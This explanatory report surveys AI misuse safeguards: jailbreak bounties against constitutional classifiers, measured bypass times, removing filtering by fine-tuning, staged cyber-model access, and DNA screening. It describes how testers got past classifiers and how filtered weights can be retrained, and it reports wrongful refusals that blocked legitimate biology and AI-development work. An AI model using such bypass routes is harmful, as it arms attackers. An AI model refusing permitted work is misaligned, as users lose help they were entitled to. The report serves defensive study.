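In adversarial training, testers or another AI model try to defeat a model's safeguards, and developers add these attacks, along with variations on them, to the training examples to teach the model the correct response. This helps most against attacks that resemble the examples. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the system that Sharma and colleagues built, notes that researchers described adversarial attacks more than ten years ago. Anthropic knew of no deep-learning model in commercial use that fully resisted them.

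Sharma and colleagues added an input classifier for requests and an output classifier for answers, both fine-tuned from versions of Claude. They started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and block. For example, it allowed explanations of school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals.

A version of Claude without refusal training wrote requests and answers for each category. The researchers translated and reworded these, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and used a model to generate more attacks. They also added harmless material so that the classifiers would not learn to block every mention of chemistry. If a new danger appears, developers can change the categories and generate new examples quickly.

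After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier uses the text so far to estimate the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also interrupts more harmless ones.

### Bounties for breaking the safeguards

Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype, meaning a method that reliably gets detailed answers to the great majority of questions in a dangerous field. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part over two months, and set ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports they received contained answers to all ten questions in even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The researchers estimated that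 participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

The prototype achieved this partly by refusing about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which would have made it useless as a product. A revised version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 per cent, and it blocked more than 95 per cent of the prompts in the automated test. However, those prompts were prepared in advance, while a real attacker can study each response and try again.

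In February 2025, Anthropic let the public try for a week to make a guarded version of Claude answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants put in about 3,700 hours. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a novice would have to find out in the laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In the earlier bounty, however, participants could collect money for answers with half the full detail, so they had less reason to look for stronger attacks.

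The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the bounty aimed only at universal jailbreaks, because a partial one would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues reply that a novice cannot check a model's answers and needs reliable help at nearly every step. In their simple model, an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each of a project's N steps and otherwise gets partial information. If only detailed answers are good enough, the chance of completing the project is 0.6^N, or about 0.6 per cent for ten steps. An expert who needs help with only two steps would have a 36 per cent chance.

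Willison's objection is therefore stronger for skilled attackers than for novices. The calculation also assumes that attackers cannot try again or look elsewhere, and that all steps are equally well protected. In the bounty, more than 30 reports obtained at least half the detail on the easiest question, but only four did so on the hardest.

### A cheaper successor

Later testers found universal jailbreaks for this design. Each classifier checked only part of the conversation, and the testers found ways to make both the request and the answer look innocent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the request. It was more robust in the paper's tests but cost 50 per cent more to run.

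To reduce the cost, they put a cheaper check in front of it. In the final version this is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model has already computed while writing its answer. The probe passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a full classifier, and the system combines their scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Combining the probe and the classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. OpenAI also uses two stages for biology, where a fast classifier picks out exchanges on the subject for closer examination.

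Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
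| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system without a probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new design saves a great deal of computation. The improvement in robustness is less certain, because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the older design's rate, they would have expected 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The systems also protected different models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and bounty payments along the way. The new design explains little of the drop in refusals from the 2025 figure of 0.38 per cent, since Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073 per cent.

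No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,736 hours. That is encouraging, but experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

A successful bypass can make the model less useful. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent under one attack method that Cunningham and colleagues examined, and to 32.3 per cent under another. A novice would struggle to notice the extra mistakes. But the gap between the two methods suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

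### What legitimate users lose

A system that refuses 0.05 per cent of traffic refuses 500 requests in a million. Almost all of these probably come from people who mean no harm, because attackers are rare. The refusals also mostly affect certain professions. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased wrongful refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions.

Anthropic accepted a much greater loss of legitimate use when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, so it diverted almost all biology requests to a less capable model. In August it narrowed the classifier that triggered these diversions, which reduced them by about 85 per cent in tests. People could then get more help with questions about symptoms or laboratory results, but Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology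 and drug development.

Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band a "safety margin". An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only requests that were probably safe anyway. A wider margin prevents more useful work, including some defensive work. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, for instance, if a refusal stops a defender from finding a flaw, an attacker can still find it.

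Hidden refusals frustrate users more than visible ones. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised for how it had limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models, and agreed to make those safeguards visible. The company also warned that users might see more wrongful refusals while it refined the classifiers.

### How long a bypass takes an expert

AISI measures robustness by the time its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak, and it has found one in every system it has tested. For biological misuse, the specialists needed 10 minutes with one leading system and more than seven hours with another released six months later. AISI attributes the differences between systems mainly to how much work companies put into their defences. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break, as capability accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness (R² =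 0.097).

Protection also varies by subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that finding a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies have since strengthened their cyber safeguards, but The Decoder reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks for agents. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

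These times come from a few specialists working on particular systems. AISI's tests also measure whether a model complies, but a model can comply and still give answers that are wrong or that a novice couldn't use. Automation may make hours of human effort a less useful measure. Forkast reports that OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of processor time, equivalent to 80 processors running for a year, to search automatically for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. In February 2026, AISI announced that automated attacks could also produce universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

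### Which attackers this stops

A state can easily spare seven hours of expert time. It can employ a team to look for bypasses all year, or build its own model. A weak actor has no such team, and AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts. In Anthropic's public demonstration, only one of the 339 participants found a universal jailbreak, even though all of them were interested enough to try. A safeguard this strong could therefore greatly reduce the number of weak actors who get dangerous help, even if it hardly slowed a state.

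Safeguards would not stop every attacker who lacks expertise in biology, because such a person can still be good at manipulating language models. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks scores what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's capabilities separately from the skill with language models needed to use it. Some attackers are also as patient as Aum Shinrikyo, and spending a few weeks looking for a jailbreak would hardly deter them. Safeguards seem most likely to stop the impulsive, unskilled attacker whom Amodei worries about.

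### Shared bypasses

This reasoning assumes that every attacker has to find a bypass alone. Suppose 1,000 people want one and each has a 1 in 300 chance of finding it. On average, only about three would succeed. But the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (299/300)^1000, or 96 per cent, and that person could share the method with all the others.

AISI's 10-minute result shows that this is a practical problem, because its experts found and used a weakness that was already public. Anthropic's draft scale therefore also includes how easily an attacker could obtain a jailbreak and how many different tasks it works on.

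Developers can repair the weakness. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of its cyber safeguards. Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone because it could not check users' nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also flags harmless programming requests more often.

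The model was available again 19 days after its withdrawal. Some of that time was spent reviewing the evidence with the government, so a repair alone might be quicker, but a model would normally stay available to attackers while it was being repaired. Anthropic says that the Amazon technique was narrow and that weaker models could find the same software flaws. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, but that someone would probably find one eventually.

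Rapid repair should work better against biological threats than against cyberattacks. Someone who needs coaching through months of laboratory work would lose that help once the developer fixed the flaw, although they could keep any instructions they had already copied. A cyberattack can be over in less than a day, as most of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs in the Zero Energy simulation were, so even a repair within two days could come too late.

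Developers can also watch for people who are looking for a bypass. Testers of the 2026 classifiers made more than 100 attempts an hour on average, and found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. Most ordinary users rarely trigger a classifier, so an account that does so dozens of times a day would stand out. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to help study and stop jailbreaks, a policy that it says has real drawbacks with customers. Monitoring is less effective against someone who got a working method from another person, because they may leave no trail of failed attempts. It can also put innocent biologists under suspicion if their work regularly triggers the classifier.

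The more widely attackers share a bypass, the sooner the developer is likely to hear about it. A small group could keep a bypass secret for longer, but a lone attacker with no contacts would then be unlikely to get it.

A weak actor may not need to defeat the best safeguards, because it can choose the least protected model that is capable enough for the task. AISI found that some recent systems were vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and developers cannot repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. AISI still sees value in protecting the most capable models, because this delays dangerous capabilities from becoming cheap and widely accessible. It calls the delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can strengthen other defences. The buffer is temporary, since the cost of developing a model with a given level of capability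 has historically fallen quickly.

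## Data filtering and models that anyone can download

According to *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, refusals and input filters are plausible safeguards only when users reach a model through a service that its developer monitors. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the input filters and remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a small body of chosen text. Data filtering should be harder to undo, because fine-tuning cannot bring out knowledge that the model never had.

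### How filtering works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in the paper behind that post, also called *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text, to see what difference the filtering made.

To define what the models should not know, they started with WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions about harmless biology closely related to the knowledge needed for weapons, and the 24,453 scientific documents that go with it. A language model drew up a list of telltale terms from those documents, and a simple program searched the training data for them. About 92 per cent of the training documents passed this check and needed no further review.

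The simplest version of the filter threw away the other 8 per cent. This wastes a lot of harmless text, since a word like "pathogen" appears in articles about food as well as in virology papers. In another version, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents checked the flagged material from the final stage of training and kept what it classed as harmless. The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model. To make up for the removed text, O'Brien and colleagues reused some of what remained, so that every model was trained on 550 billion tokens.

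O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether filtering had removed the dangerous knowledge and whether it had harmed the models' other abilities. Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. On WMDP-Bio, random guessing should score 25 per cent, but always picking the longest answer scores 46. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder test in which the model never saw the options side by side. On the harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Tests of general knowledge and common sense showed no clear loss.

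### How much retraining it withstands

O'Brien and colleagues next attacked their models by fine-tuning them on the WMDP-Bio documents. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. Stephen Casper, who led the study with O'Brien, said in a University of Oxford statement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

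That claim is too strong, because the attack used only about 0.06 per cent as much text as the original training, which the paper acknowledges is not a large amount. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of reversing the safeguard at less than $100 in rented computing, provided the attacker already has suitable text.

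Finding the text may be the harder part. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and O'Brien and colleagues think that a collection good enough for fine-tuning might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. This would be a serious obstacle to a novice, because a person who could pick out the right papers would already know much of what the filter had removed. But once one person has retrained a model and posted it online, everyone else can download it.

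A filtered model can also use dangerous text that a user gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models could answer them well when given the relevant abstract. The researchers play down the danger because a user who can find a passage could read it without the model. Zhang and colleagues' computer trial offers weak support for this view, since AI made no clear difference on the one task where every novice had the relevant paper. But many novices could find a virology paper and not understand it, and language models are good at explaining difficult papers.

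### Erasing knowledge after training

Filtering requires a developer to train a model from scratch, so it would be much cheaper to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished one, which researchers call unlearning. One common method, RMU, adjusts the weights until the model's internal response to dangerous text resembles random noise, and is meant to leave its response to other text unchanged. Another, circuit breaking, redirects the internal response to dangerous text so that the model can no longer use that response.

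Before any tampering, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions. But it seems to hide knowledge more than remove it. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, not aimed at biology, quickly made it fail. The same fine-tuning restored none of the knowledge missing from the filtered models. A company that fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on its own documents could therefore undo the safeguard by accident.

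Circuit breaking had the advantage of stopping models from using dangerous passages supplied by the user, so combining it with filtering covered more kinds of attack than either did alone. None of the defences the researchers tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. They also trained models on corrupted versions of the papers to teach them false biology, but this often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions.

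### Later experiments

In the same month as *Deep Ignorance*, Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which tested removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. The model's score on harmful questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent; guessing would score 25 per cent. Chen and colleagues call this a 33 per cent reduction because the model lost a third of its margin over chance. The unfiltered model knew so little that the experiment is a poor guide to how filtering would affect a capable one. Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning attacks to later work.

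Chen and colleagues' most useful finding may be that it is hard to judge a filter in advance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of their classifiers at recognising harmful documents that a language model had written for the purpose. But when they added it to the filter as a second check, the trained model answered harmful questions slightly better than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

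Dangerous facts can also appear in otherwise harmless documents, and models can learn from them. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from stray phrases in English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They lacked the resources to train models big enough to have dangerous skills, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. With document filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. With token filtering, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth.

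The filtered models still answered questions about health, but often with confident nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered one, although some researchers had worried that a model needs to understand a subject to refuse questions about it. The model trained on filtered documents learned to refuse poorly, and rejected many harmless questions as well.

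In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering removed more of the targeted capability as models grew. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, report that *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) found the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters. They found it again in protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. After they removed viral proteins from the training data, larger models lost more of their ability to predict how mutations affect viral proteins than smaller models did, but almost none of their ability with other proteins.

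Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the model's ability to predict viral sequences, at a cost of roughly a dollar at 150 million parameters and between $47 and $79 at 3 billion. The cost rises with size and could become an obstacle for much larger models, but it is trivial at present. This matters in practice because the developers of two well-known biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, relied on filters of this kind when they released the weights. Most of the missing sequences are in public databases, so an attacker would not have to search for suitable data, as they might when attacking a language model. However, a novice would struggle to use a protein model for anything, filtered or not.

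In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) supplemented the filter with extra training steps. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one that made the model worse at predicting the medical documents the filter had removed. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to make a model with about a billion parameters predict such text as well as one trained on unfiltered data.

| Safeguard | Tokens needed (millions) | Relative to document filtering |
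|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 | 1 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 | 20 |

At about 6,000 tokens a paper, a twentyfold improvement means that an attacker needs only about 350 papers, up from 17. Both amounts are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because Glarou and Jaggi's models were smaller, and probably also because matching the general patterns of medical text is easier than learning to answer questions correctly. Even so, the table suggests that erasure adds little to a model whose developer has already filtered its data, and that the best time to suppress a capability is while the model is still learning.

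Nobody outside the companies knows how well filtering works on the largest models. OpenAI said it filtered hazardous biology from the training data of its 2025 open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). But Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about this. O'Brien and colleagues found that no developer had said precisely how much it removed or how it checked the result.

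### Which knowledge a filter can remove

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. It has worked much less well against toxic language, which doesn't depend on any particular fact. Parts of virology are well suited to filtering, because a few thousand specialist papers may contain most of what has been written about making a certain family of viruses more dangerous, and removing them would affect few people outside the field.

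Data filtering is poorly suited to limiting cyber skill. A programmer who repairs a flaw has to understand how someone could exploit it, so the same manuals and discussions teach both. A filter could remove ready-made attack tools and write-ups of famous break-ins, but a model that was good at programming and knew how networks work would still have most of what it needed to plan an attack. The models that solved AISI's Zero Energy simulation, for example, worked out their own attack. To prevent that, a developer would have to remove so much ordinary computing material that few people would want the model. This conclusion is inferred from the nature of the subject, since the experiments above concern biology, medicine and weapons.

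Even in biology, a filtered model keeps much of the knowledge an attacker could use. In the laboratory trial of novices, people struggled with cell culture and with choosing the right pieces of DNA. Both are everyday work in medical research, so no sensible filter would remove information about them. If Jia, Bostock and Mak are right that the simplest misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, a filtered model could still help someone with much of it. Filtering would help most against an attacker who needed specialist facts and did not know where to find them.

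A strong enough model might also work out some of what the filter removed. It is unlikely to work out facts that people learn only from experiments, such as which mutations help a particular virus to spread. Maiwald and colleagues' results fit this view, because their models mostly failed to make up for missing data on one viral family by learning from others. A model could work out methods more easily, since a general course in molecular biology may cover each part of a procedure without putting the parts together.

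There is already some sign that filtered models can partly recover lost abilities by training on permitted material. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it regained 63 per cent of the performance it had lost in predicting the effects of viral mutations. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend towards more effective filtering could reverse in very large models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past the filter. They take some comfort that a model would have to reason at length to fill the gaps in its knowledge, which would give a classifier more to catch, but this helps only with a hosted model.

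### How capability spreads

Filtering by the leading companies would also matter less if many others could soon build an equally capable model without it. Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why this tends to happen in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They write the performance p that a developer gets for an investment of i dollars in computing as

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where f_h converts dollars into computing operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a. The price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, while the computing needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

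Together, those rates would cut the cost of a given level of performance by a factor of about 3.6 a year. A model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $175,000 five years later. Image recognition may be a poor guide to language models, though the one language comparison Pilz and his co-authors give shows a similar drop. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later a company claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

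This lets more people afford any given level of performance, which the paper calls the access effect, and gives everyone more performance for the same money, which it calls the performance effect. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and have some time to prepare defences before others catch up.

Few weak actors will ever train a large model, even at a fraction of today's prices. For them, the access effect matters mainly because it increases the number of organisations that could release one, and a single release makes the model available to everyone, whatever it cost to train. Suppose that each developer able to build a dangerous model independently has a 10 per cent chance of publishing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 41 per cent with five such developers and 88 per cent with twenty.

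Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones overall. In July, AISI put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. The laboratory trial of novices took more than a year, so if a similar trial began the day a new closed model came out, equally capable open-weight models would probably be available before the results were. The average lag may not hold for every skill, however, and it could be longer or shorter for laboratory biology than for programming.

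### The dispute over open release

Open-weight models have advantages over hosted ones. They make it harder for a few companies to control the technology, and independent researchers can examine and modify them in ways that a hosted service does not allow. A developer also cannot cut off access to a model that users have downloaded. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, every customer lost access at once, including those who were using it to defend networks. A hospital that runs a downloaded model avoids that risk and can keep its patients' records on its own computers.

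Supporters can also argue that one more release does little harm once equally capable weights are in circulation. This is a good defence of a model that only catches up with others, but it does not cover the first open-weight model to reach a dangerous level of skill, which someone must release before the argument can apply to later models at that level.

The main argument for conditions on release is that a release is permanent. It therefore makes sense to test an open-weight model more thoroughly before release than a hosted one, and to test it after fine-tuning on dangerous material, since an attacker would use the fine-tuned version. Pilz, Heim and Brown also want governments to watch for capabilities that strongly favour attack and to prepare ways of limiting their spread.

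Researchers who study filtering have made different choices about releasing their models. O'Brien and colleagues published theirs, which were weaker than other open-weight models of the same size, so that others could study them. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their weights and fine-tuning code because their results show how few resources someone would need to undo the filtering of viral data.

Requiring developers to filter narrow areas of biology before an open release looks like a reasonable compromise. Filtering takes little computing power and seems to do little harm to a model's other abilities. It may also burden legitimate scientists less than a refusal would, because a vaccine laboratory can restore the missing knowledge with its own data, using the same cheap fine-tuning available to an attacker. The filter would still stop people who lacked the skill to retrain a model, at least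 until someone published a retrained copy.

No similar compromise is available for cyber skill. If filtering cannot separate attack skills from ordinary programming, a developer who considers a model too dangerous can only delay its release or withhold the weights. Either choice keeps the model from defenders who want to search their own code for flaws without sending that code to another company. A delay by one developer achieves little if a competitor in another country publishes a similar model in the meantime.

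## Limits on access, materials and targets

A developer that keeps a model's weights to itself can choose who uses the model and for what. It can check customers' identities, watch accounts for patterns of misuse, and release a new model in stages, starting with a small group of vetted users. These controls help where classifiers struggle, because a professional tester, unlike most attackers, can name an employer and a client who agreed to the test.

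### Staged release of cyber models

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in stages, beginning in April 2026. It thought no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). About 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, got access through Project Glasswing so they could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic set aside $100 million in usage credits for the project. In June it gave access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026).

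Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a larger programme with three levels of verified access, which absorbed Glasswing in October. To test the levels, Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multi-stage cyber operations, five times each, under different safeguards. The table draws on Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

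| Level | Who can get it | Work allowed | Test operations completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Anyone | Reviewing code, patching known flaws | 0 of 50 |
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, some individual researchers | Also investigating incidents and analysing malware | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team | Organisations only | Also attacking systems with the owner's permission | 34 of 50 |
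| Specialized | A few organisations, vetted with the US government | Also testing power grids, flight systems and the like | 67.6%, the rate without safeguards |

The results suggest that the levels work as Anthropic intended when users don't try to get round them. They also show how much the levels depend on vetting. An organisation with Red Team access gets almost the full ability of the model, so a mistaken approval would be dangerous. Anthropic therefore asks for proof of the organisation's identity and a phishing-resistant login method, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. It also normally keeps data so that it can look for misuse.

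OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026) reports that in May the company offered GPT-5.5 to the public with standard safeguards, a less restricted version to verified defenders, and a permissive version for authorised attack testing. A "Critical" cyber rating, covered in Kovacs's *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (2026), led OpenAI to restrict the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra. ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* reports that the company also suspended internal uses of Astra that could not meet stricter controls.

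Vetting should stop most weak actors, because a loner with no employer and no record of security work has little to show a reviewer. It is less likely to stop someone with a respectable background. The student in the Changsha group had been an intern at a security company, and the man investigators blamed for the anthrax letters worked in a government biodefence laboratory. A thief could also take over an approved account, although monitoring might reveal a sudden change in how the account was used.

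Staged release also doesn't restrict other companies' models. By May, GPT-5.5 could complete one of the simulated attacks that Mythos Preview could. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models in the same class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. The value of a restriction that lasts only months depends on what defenders do in that time.

### Did defenders use the head start?

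Large software makers have been finding and fixing more flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. That was more than ten times as many as were found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

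CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. Punto Informatico reports that over 9,300 patches have been released. These totals can't be used to calculate a repair rate, because the figures come from a survey with only 33 responses and the partners classified their findings in different ways. It is also unclear how many of these flaws the partners would have repaired without the model.

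Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, has benefited much less. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public register of flaws the company had found. In early November, Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings and marked 217 as fixed. Over the previous two months, it had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The register probably misses some fixes, since it lists only about a fifth of the findings and VulnCheck traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic by other means. VulnCheck also sells information about software flaws, so it competes for attention with the projects it criticises. Even so, the register would have to miss a very large number of fixes for repairs to have kept pace with findings.

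People are the main bottleneck. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that by October Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. The company has since sent thousands of unverified reports to maintainers who agreed to receive them but have even less time to check them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. Some other maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

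Queueing models of cyber defence predicted such a backlog. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the version released in November is even better at finding flaws, so the pressure will probably grow. When Anthropic (2026) announced further help for defenders in October, it acknowledged that it had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

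VulnCheck knows of only two cases in which attackers exploited any of the 442 catalogued flaws. The flaws may have been less useful to attackers than Anthropic had implied, or keeping them secret until a patch was ready may have prevented attacks.

So the head start produced many more repairs where an organisation had staff to make them. It did much less for under-resourced maintainers.

### Screening orders for DNA

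A biological attack requires physical material, whereas a cyberattacker may need only a computer. In 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, carried a dozen test tubes into a briefing for US officials. RAND describes the contents as ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if properly assembled. Casagrande said that a chatbot had given him the recipe. His demonstration suggests that a specialist could obtain the ingredients, but it is poor evidence about novices because he was an expert and had not made the finished product.

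Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If there is a worrying match, staff look into the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that many suppliers follow a protocol written by an industry consortium, but that membership is voluntary. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it can win business from one that screens.

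Database checks work best when a dangerous sequence resembles a known one. Gammack, whose company screens orders, warns that these checks become less reliable when AI redesigns a sequence but preserves its harmful function. The agents that did well on ABC-Bench's screening task worked entirely on a computer and did not have to get past a supplier's staff, who might have questioned the customer.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose, for illustration, that exactly 80 per cent of suppliers screen and that 90 per cent of those recognise a dangerous order. A dangerous order sent to a random supplier would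 go through 28 per cent of the time, because 20 per cent of suppliers do not screen and another 8 per cent screen but miss it.

If refused customers could try other suppliers, someone who approached five would have about an 81 per cent chance of getting at least one order filled. If the first refusal led the police to intervene, the chance would stay at 28 per cent. Reporting suspicious orders therefore matters a great deal, as does another of Sentinel Bio's goals, keeping attackers from knowing which suppliers are lax.

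### What the rules require

The United States has moved from voluntary guidance towards enforceable rules. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, analyses a new White House policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The policy was issued on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers, screen all but the shortest orders, report suspicious ones and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening software and test it by posing as an attacker.

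The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's laboratory. New machines must run only jobs authorised by verified screening, except for limited offline use under set conditions. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can also count against their institution.

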